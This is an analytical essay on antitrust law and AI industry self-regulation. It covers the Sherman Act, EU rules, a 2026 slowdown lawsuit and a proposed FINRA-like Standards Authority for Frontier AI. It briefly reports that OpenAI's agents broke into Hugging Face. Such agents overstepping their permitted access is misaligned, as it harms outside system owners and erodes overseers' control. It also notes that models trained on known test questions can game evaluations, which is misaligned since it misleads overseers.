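Incident reporting and common test methods should transfer best. Developers give up little by adopting them, and they learn from one another's failures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have already disclosed break-ins. But companies can't report what they haven't noticed, and they may keep quiet about incidents that could bring lawsuits. Common tests also need better benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks and verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four.

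The conditions hold less well for security rules and safeguards against misuse. A developer has its own reasons to protect its weights, because a thief who copies them takes its product, but outsiders can't easily inspect that protection. Safeguards against misuse mostly benefit third parties, but researchers can probe them in any released model, so a consortium could check them. This would probably stop casual misuse by its members' customers, but a determined attacker can turn to a careless developer, or download a model and strip out its safeguards. The gene synthesis industry has the same problem with buyers who look for a less careful supplier.

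Limits on building or releasing models transfer least well from the older cases to frontier AI. Companies lose the most by following them when the race is closest, and nearly every capable developer needs to join. The limits also depend on thresholds that a company and its reviewers can disagree about even when they have seen the same evidence. A limit on release is easier to enforce than one on training, because everyone can see a release. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos resembles the biologists' halt of 1974, since both were narrow and meant to last while people prepared. Open-weight models are months behind, so the leading companies could not make such a limit last much longer than that on their own.

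## Does the law let rivals bind one another, and will it enforce what they write?

The older cases apply least well to limits on releasing models, which are also among the private rules most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Customers who sue and win collect three times their losses, and in the clearest cases executives can go to prison.

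### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without considering whether it was true. Congress had decided in passing the Sherman Act that competition serves the public, and the justices would not let a trade group argue the opposite about its own market. They added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the Act.

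A group can still defend a rule by showing that it improves competition. Few customers can test an AI model for hidden faults, so a common test might help them choose between developers. But a rule against releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen mostly protects people who aren't customers. Customers get the product later or not at all, so the developers' defence would look much like the engineers' unsuccessful one.

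Antitrust authorities have twice pursued car makers over agreements about technical progress. In 1969 the American manufacturers settled a suit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to the companies' shared design for the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. A judge might treat AI developers differently because they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a remedy. Still, officials in both cases treated the pace of innovation as something rivals must compete on.

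### When a standards body breaks the law

Every technical standard involves some agreement among competitors. Courts usually tolerate this because standards help buyers and let products work together, but courts are less lenient when members use the process against a rival.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers that most states have made law. In 1971 an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees. He helped draft a letter asking the society about a feature of a device sold by a newcomer, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman, who had also worked on the letter, wrote a reply implying that the device was unsafe. The executive's company used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme.

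In 1980, Allied Tube, a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring, and other steel companies packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 recruits, who helped defeat a proposal to allow plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. Many states copy the association's electrical code into law, so Allied Tube claimed the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1988. An AI consortium could face a similar case if, for example, it adopted a test that only models on a developer's own servers could pass. Open-weight competitors would ask a court whether the danger justified shutting them out.

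The procedure a consortium follows when it excludes someone can also affect whether the exclusion is legal. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, lost his direct telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange after the Exchange ordered them to disconnect him. Because the Exchange gave him neither a reason nor a hearing, the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that it had broken antitrust law. The Court narrowed that rule in 1985, holding that a missing hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal, and that courts should automatically condemn an expulsion only in limited circumstances, such as when the group controls something its competitors need. A consortium whose approval gave access to cloud providers would come close to meeting that condition, so the power that made it effective would also attract legal scrutiny.

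Congress gave standards bodies partial antitrust protection in 2004. If a body has open and balanced procedures, decides by consensus and allows appeals, courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. If it also notifies the government, it pays only single rather than triple damages. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. An invitation-only body run by three developers would probably not qualify. A related law gives similar protection to joint research ventures and their members.

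In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors), a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, outsiders can use the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A binding safety norm may not meet the last condition. Such a norm can still be lawful, but the companies may have to prove that it benefits consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place.

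### From shared tests to a common pause

Suppose three leading developers worry that their next models will help people make biological weapons, and they consider four agreements.

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Whether to test, and what to release and when | Usually lawful if they keep launch dates, prices and product plans out of it |
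| Run a common minimum test | Whether to release the model after the test | Probably lawful if the test has a technical basis and is open to others |
| Release no model that scores above a threshold | What to do with models below the threshold | Serious risk, because rivals jointly keep a product off the market |
| Pause training for six months | Very little about new models during the pause | Greatest risk, because it resembles an ordinary limit on output |

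The first agreement barely affects competition, provided the engineers don't discuss release schedules. A company that learns its rival won't launch until March can slow its own work until then, and competition law exists to prevent that kind of understanding. The second agreement adds a cost and perhaps a few weeks to a release. It is fairly safe legally as long as a company that dislikes the result may still release the model and accept its customers' reaction.

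The third agreement removes that choice, and requiring every model to pass a "minimum test" before release amounts to the same agreement. It is more likely to be lawful if independent scientists set the threshold, the evidence of danger is strong, and each company decides separately whether to follow it. But letting companies decide separately would also make it easier for them to leave. The fourth agreement covers harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so the companies would struggle to show that a narrower agreement wouldn't work.

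Any one of the companies could lawfully pause alone and publicly explain why. Antitrust law therefore most restricts the joint commitments that would solve the developers' collective action problem.

### The slowdown lawsuit

A court may soon have to rule on such an agreement. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They argue that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

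The plaintiffs say the companies made the deal in public, and they have no leaked documents. In their account it began with Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for a slower pace and a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety.

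This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A careful company might ask for a waiver before agreeing to anything, and a company can call on competitors to slow down without reaching an agreement with them. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the models were worse than they otherwise would have been, even though the companies kept releasing new ones that autumn. As of 3 October, no judge had certified the case as a class action (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

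If such a case succeeded, developers that kept their promise to pause could owe large damages for doing so. For example, if 20 million subscribers each paid 20 dollars a month and a jury found that a pause made the service 5 percent less valuable, each month of the pause would cost the companies 20 million dollars in damages, or 60 million after tripling.

### Would officials allow it?

American officials have mostly reacted coldly to requests for an antitrust exemption. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He saw this as a request for barriers to entry, though he was giving a personal opinion and said President Trump would set the policy. Law360's *Trump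 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Officials have not all settled on one answer. A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Teresa Ribera, the European competition chief in that headline, was speaking in New York on 17 September. In an extract published by the European Commission, she said a key focus of her enforcement was stopping large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI. Gail Slater, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a speech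 on a similar theme the year before, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*.

Companies can ask for advice before they act. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan, the FTC can issue advisory opinions, and the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. None of these stops a customer from suing. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but several wanted such guidance. One objected that even guidance should not weigh safety against lost competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it. Another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

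*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrower, bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would exempt AI laboratories from antitrust law only when they share information about threats. The exemption would cover warnings about attackers but not an agreement to pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues already leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

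The Defense Production Act offers an existing route that could cover even limits on release. It lets federal officials sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies for national defence, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Such an agreement requires formal findings and official supervision, so the White House's request that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI settle standards among themselves would not be enough. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme among oil companies gave the companies no immunity.

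### Can a private body use public power?

A statute could remove much of the antitrust problem by making membership compulsory and putting a government agency in charge. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that FINRA can coordinate the conduct of more than 3,000 competing firms without antitrust liability because Congress authorized the arrangement by law. But the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, limits private bodies' use of government power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for everyone else. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal agency decided.

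Recent cases concern how much the agency must decide, and when. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because Alpine would have been out of business before any government review. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

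The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress empowered in 2020, has had more trouble in court. One appeals court struck down its rule-making power in 2022 because the FTC could reject its rules but not change them. Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the Authority could investigate and punish people with too little supervision, while another appeals court upheld the arrangement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the conflicting rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider in light of a case about telephone subsidies, in which it had accepted a private administrator's role because a federal agency made the final decisions.

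Thomas would therefore give a new federal agency the final say over an AI body's rules and penalties. That should be enough under the older cases, but the body could also suspend a model whose developer had skipped a required test, and this power looks more open to legal challenge after Alpine. A developer with one main product might lose most of its income before an official reviewed the order. But if the model were really dangerous, waiting for a review could leave it in use for weeks. The safest design is probably for the body to recommend a suspension and for an agency official to sign it, within hours if necessary. A purely voluntary consortium avoids this problem because it has no government power to misuse, but it can't make anyone join.

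### How courts and regulators can give a private norm force

Even when nobody has to join a consortium, the law can press companies to follow a private norm in several ways.

| Route | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | What a company has promised another party | Anything from outsiders, or a promise that breaks competition law | Available now |
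| Negligence | Compensation for harm caused by carelessness | Precautions before anyone is hurt | Old doctrine, little tested on frontier safety norms |
| Deception law | Truthful statements to customers | A promise in the first place, or keeping a policy for ever | In force |
| Adoption into American regulation | Compliance by everyone the regulation covers | Compliance with later editions that no official has adopted | No federal rule for frontier safety standards |
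| EU code of practice | A way of meeting duties in the AI Act | Signing | In use, with fines for breaking the underlying duties possible since August 2026 |
| EU harmonised standards | Nothing directly, but following one creates a presumption of compliance | Use of that particular standard | Behind their original timetable |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework | Any particular threshold | In force since January 2026 |

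A consortium that wanted enforceable fines could write them into a contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to compensate. If a developer skips a test and nobody is hurt, its competitors may have lost very little. A fine large enough to outweigh hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue could therefore fail in court. A cloud provider's right to end its service would be easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on calculating damages.

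Negligence law can apply to companies that never signed an agreement. In 1928 two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tugs had proper sets either. Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. If most frontier developers ran a certain test, a victim could use a developer's failure to run it as evidence of carelessness, but a developer that ran it could still lose.

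This gives companies a mild reason to follow a strong norm, but it also discourages them from writing one, since plaintiffs may quote the norm against them. It also works only after someone has been hurt and can prove the cause. Thomas adds that developers will discount the cost of a catastrophe because they could not pay for one.

Deception law applies when a company tells customers something false that matters to them. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. The 2011 settlement included no fine, which is typical when the FTC uses its general power over deceptive statements. Customers can also sue under state law. A California magistrate judge has let part of a suit go ahead over how Anthropic advertised the amount of use subscribers get for their money, finding the advertising "plausibly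 misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. A safety pledge is harder to enforce this way, because customers would have to show that it influenced them, and a company can usually change a policy openly without having lied.

Regulators can also copy a private standard into law, as states did with the boiler and electrical codes. This binds everyone the regulation covers, including companies that opposed the standard. But when a federal agency adopts a standard by reference, it adopts one edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency acts again. This delay is a serious problem for AI tests that may need changing every few months.

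### Europe's code and California's law

The EU's AI Act gets around some of this by putting general duties in the law and leaving the details to other documents. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts, with help from companies and other groups, drafted a code of practice that describes how to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does. Fines for breaching those duties can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

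For a leading developer with the annual revenue of 65 billion dollars mentioned earlier, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be almost 2 billion, about seven times the estimated 270 million that a month's delay might cost. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, it would need to catch about one breach in seven to make skipping the delay unprofitable. But it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, and the code leaves developers considerable room to judge what risk is acceptable.

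Harmonised standards are meant to go further. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. Thomas notes that industry participants make up most of these bodies. The bodies' AI work has so far concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the code matters more for frontier models.

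California's SB 53 gives legal force to rules that companies write for themselves. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. That should make breaches more likely to be discovered than under the voluntary promises.

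Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most 1 million dollars per violation. A single fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to gain 270 million dollars from a breach, even if the state were certain to notice.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which the law had not required it to make or keep.

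## Could the AI companies' planned standards authority bind them?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no other company or official had a say in the decision. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote their promises into the rules of a shared standards authority, each would find it harder to drop one quietly. How much harder would depend on the authority's powers, which the companies have said little about in public.

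### How the plan arose

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that the companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a similar body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The body would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including open-weight and foreign ones, would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis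 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

His competitors liked the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which added to the concern about untested models. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that version, the SEC, which supervises FINRA, would have overseen the authority.

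On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. The Straits Times reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes" and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such predictions irresponsible. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council eight days later that OpenAI would slow down.

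The companies have said that much openly, but most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports, citing such sources, that the three companies had been talking before Amodei's call. On 24 September The Information reported that they would set up the body without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan writes that the companies had first wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to open opposition from Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against a standards body.

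By then, the working group was discussing possible leaders. 李 lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but adds that nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive.

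The reported plan leaves out the government supervisor that Google and Hassabis had both proposed. OpenAI also wanted a federal law, and wrote in its blueprint for one, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". By the founders' own published standards, the planned body would not be enough by itself.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA's power comes from the law that requires brokers to join it. A firm it expels must stop dealing with the public. Thomas contrasts this with stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organisations. Brokers have no alternative to FINRA, but a company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list its shares on another.

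FINRA writes its own rules under the SEC's supervision. A major change needs a period of public comment and then the SEC's approval, which together often take a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

FINRA's examiners visit firms and go through their records. A broker who refuses to hand over documents can lose the right to work in the industry for that alone. When the examiners find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay its customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

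The table compares these arrangements with what reporters had learned about the AI authority by late September.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Board | Majority independent of the industry | Unknown, though Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives |
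| Funding | Members' fees | Unknown, though Hassabis expected mostly industry money |
| Rules | Most of a broker's conduct | Testing before release, incident reports, and how to carry out earlier voluntary promises |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Outside auditors whom it certifies, with its own testing role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None announced |
| Appeals | FINRA, the SEC, then the courts | None announced |

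The authority has a programme for writing rules, but so far it lacks nearly everything that makes FINRA's rules binding. The programme could still be useful. Developers now set their own safety thresholds, and a common standard would make it harder for a developer to move a threshold its model is about to reach. Rules on who may audit a developer would also fill a gap in the White House accord that the same companies signed in September.

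Whether the authority tests models itself may matter more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. Kahn notes that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. An authority with its own testers and ample computing power could find faults that an overstretched government office would miss. If it only certified auditors, it would depend on what they chose to look for.

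Google's June paper suggests that, until common standards exist, those audits might be annual checks of whether a company had followed its own frontier safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the new body. Confidentiality would keep a model's weaknesses from attackers, but it would also spare a careless developer public embarrassment, one of the few penalties that a body without legal powers can impose. INPO keeps its nuclear inspections secret too, but the plants it inspects also answer to a government regulator.

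### FINRA's own failures

Despite its powers, FINRA has often been lenient with its largest members. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a worse record. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, and the association had to give the public more seats on its board. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority again.

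Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. Kahn quotes him as saying that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. For example, if proper supervision costs a firm 10 million dollars a year and neglecting it brings a fine of 15 million every third year, neglect saves the firm an average of 5 million a year.

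FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". It labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in disputes with brokers, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding offenders, but if the label was needed, it is hard to explain why FINRA didn't use it at all that year.

In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), the legal scholar Andrew Tuch found that FINRA seldom disciplined the investment bankers who advise companies on mergers, although its rules of conduct also apply to them. FINRA spends much of its effort on protecting small investors. Its neglect of the bankers is a worrying precedent for AI, because frontier developers resemble a few powerful banks far more than thousands of small brokerages.

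Thomas, by contrast, sees the industry's small size as an advantage. Bernard Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers, whereas an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members to watch. That should help it notice misconduct, but it wouldn't make punishment easier, because each member would supply a large part of its budget and could threaten to fight the body in court for years. For this reason, Thomas wants strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

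### Other ways to build it

Thomas would fix the missing parts by statute. Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organisation under the agency's supervision. He suggests turning the existing Frontier Model Forum into that organisation. Each member would have a board seat alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. The rules could cover red-teaming, minimum testing periods and outside audits, and updates to a test could take effect at once. A company that ran the tests would no longer lose ground to an American competitor that skipped them. On paper, this design does best at covering developers and limiting the competitive disadvantage of complying. Its weakness is that it needs an act of Congress that would survive a constitutional challenge. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives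 Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a paper on that constitutional question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes that the government license several competing private standards bodies. Membership would be voluntary, but a developer that joined one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Losing that protection would make expulsion expensive. For example, if the protection saved a developer $200 million a year, losing it for two years would cost $400 million, more than the $270 million that delaying a new model by a month might cost.

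Developers could look for the most lenient body, much as banks before 2008 could choose which agency rated their mortgage securities. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government withdraw the licence of any lax body. All its members would then lose their protection, so they would have a reason to watch one another. Thomas doubts that this pressure would work in a body with only a few members.

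Stock exchanges already compete over rules in this way, and one has proposed AI safety standards. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), the standards would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The public reports go further than the confidential audits in Google's paper. But a developer that found the standards too strict could list its shares on Nasdaq instead.

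California's SB 813, still a bill when Thomas described it in April 2026, combines liability benefits with more government control. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies against them. Thomas objects that the companies would have no direct role in writing the standards, so the commission would lack their knowledge and fall behind. Leaving them out may be an advantage, though, since they could still give evidence to the commission without voting on its rules. His stronger objection is that participation is voluntary, so a developer in a close race could forgo the benefits.

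Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries about the supervisor instead. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, and that an AI regulator would too. He proposes an independent board like those that write accounting standards, with auditors to check each developer against the board's standards. The international accounting board began in 1973 as a club of the profession. When the SEC refused to recognise its rules, the members reformed it. From 2001 its standard-writers worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its decisions.

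Of these designs, this one best answers the charge that companies would write their own rules, but it offers less of a way to make them obey. The board's independence makes the international accounting standards credible, but they bind companies because more than 140 jurisdictions require their use. Auditors can also fail, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that also paid it large consulting fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors.

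Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a public regulator from the start, with the power to block a model immediately. He favours an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners before they carry passengers. A developer couldn't resign from such an agency or outvote it. But the agency would still need experts. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A standards board could write the release criteria that, as ARI notes, officials have not specified, so the two designs could work together.

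### Whose interests would the authority serve?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the "cartel" charge, accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks whose interests they would protect. Axios adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

Hassabis's answer is to exempt any model below the frontier, and Thomas points out that a company spending billions on computing power can afford the paperwork. Both replies address cost, but not the possibility that a rule happens to suit the founders' products. Cohere may also become a frontier developer, and by then its competitors would have settled the rules. Independent directors and a public comment period from the first day would address much of Gomez's complaint, but nobody has yet announced either for the new authority.

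Open-weight developers have a further reason to complain, because they may miss the period when the rules take shape. According to 李, the working group doesn't expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later. Until then, they escape the duties. For the public, the exemption leaves out models that anyone can download and that trail the leaders by months.

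Foreign developers are even harder to reach. If the United States made the tests a condition of sale, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass them. Kahn points out that this would not cover a powerful model that a government built for its own military. According to Axios, Altman prefers an American-led international forum that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. Such access would matter less to China, which has several strong developers, than to a country with none.

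Another objection is that the companies would help design their own tests. Hassabis accepts this at first, because the developers have much of the expertise, but he wants the body to become skilled enough to write tests that the companies can't see in advance. A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, and a good score then shows little about how the model behaves elsewhere. The change from shared to secret tests needs a date, or the companies could put it off indefinitely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, asks for a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory rules and for independent audits of whether companies meet them.

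Critics also fear that the authority will delay legislation. Steele (2026), in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part but can't replace public oversight. According to 李's account of a report in The Information, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* grants that the companies' offer is self-serving, but would still accept it if it were made enforceable.

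One of Google's own examples shows how long it can take for voluntary rules to become enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes rules for the power grid, began in 1968 as a voluntary council of utilities after a large blackout. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had broken the council's rules. The voluntary rules gave the government a text and a body of experts to build on, but Congress didn't make such rules compulsory until 2005, 37 years after the council was founded.

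### The day after a broken rule

Suppose the authority requires members to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. One member's new model scores above the limit, so the rules require stronger safeguards and a second test. The company thinks the limit is too cautious, and a competitor is about to launch, so it releases the model to all its customers anyway. The table shows what the authority could do next.

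| Action | Without a statute | With a statute like the one Thomas proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Demand the test records | Only if the company agreed to this in advance | Yes, if Congress gives it FINRA's powers |
| Tell the public | Yes, unless its own rules keep results confidential | Yes |
| Take the model offline | No | Yes, probably with an official's signature |
| Fine the company | Only a sum fixed by contract that a court would uphold | Yes, subject to appeal |
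| Expel the company | Yes, but it can go on selling the model | Yes, and this could end its frontier business |
| Recall copies that people have downloaded | No | No |

Without a statute, a model that failed the authority's test would stay on sale while the authority tried to get it suspended. The authority would first call the company's chief executive. If that failed, it could withdraw its certification and announce that the model had not passed. It could also warn the cloud providers that host the model, but they would need a contract that let them suspend it. If the authority had a contract with the company, it could ask a court for an emergency order, but the judge would have to weigh a disputed test against the company's immediate loss of revenue.

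Officials already hold back some releases, so they could intervene. The authority's announcement might give them good grounds to act, but they would be using their own power and could decide to do nothing. The release might also break California's SB 53 if the company's published safety framework promised to follow the authority's tests, but enforcing that law would take longer, and its fines are too small to deter a leading developer.

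Under Thomas's statute, the authority could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If it hesitated to act against one of its own members, the supervising agency might be able to go to court itself. The company could appeal, but customers would lose access to the model in the meantime. The authority would need to be fairly sure of its test, because a mistaken suspension could cost the company tens of millions of dollars a week and drive customers to competitors whose models were no safer.

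A statute would also stop a company from avoiding the rules by leaving the authority. If membership were voluntary, a company that expected its model to fail the test could resign before releasing it, and the authority could no longer punish the company. US law requires a brokerage that resigns from FINRA to stop dealing with the public.
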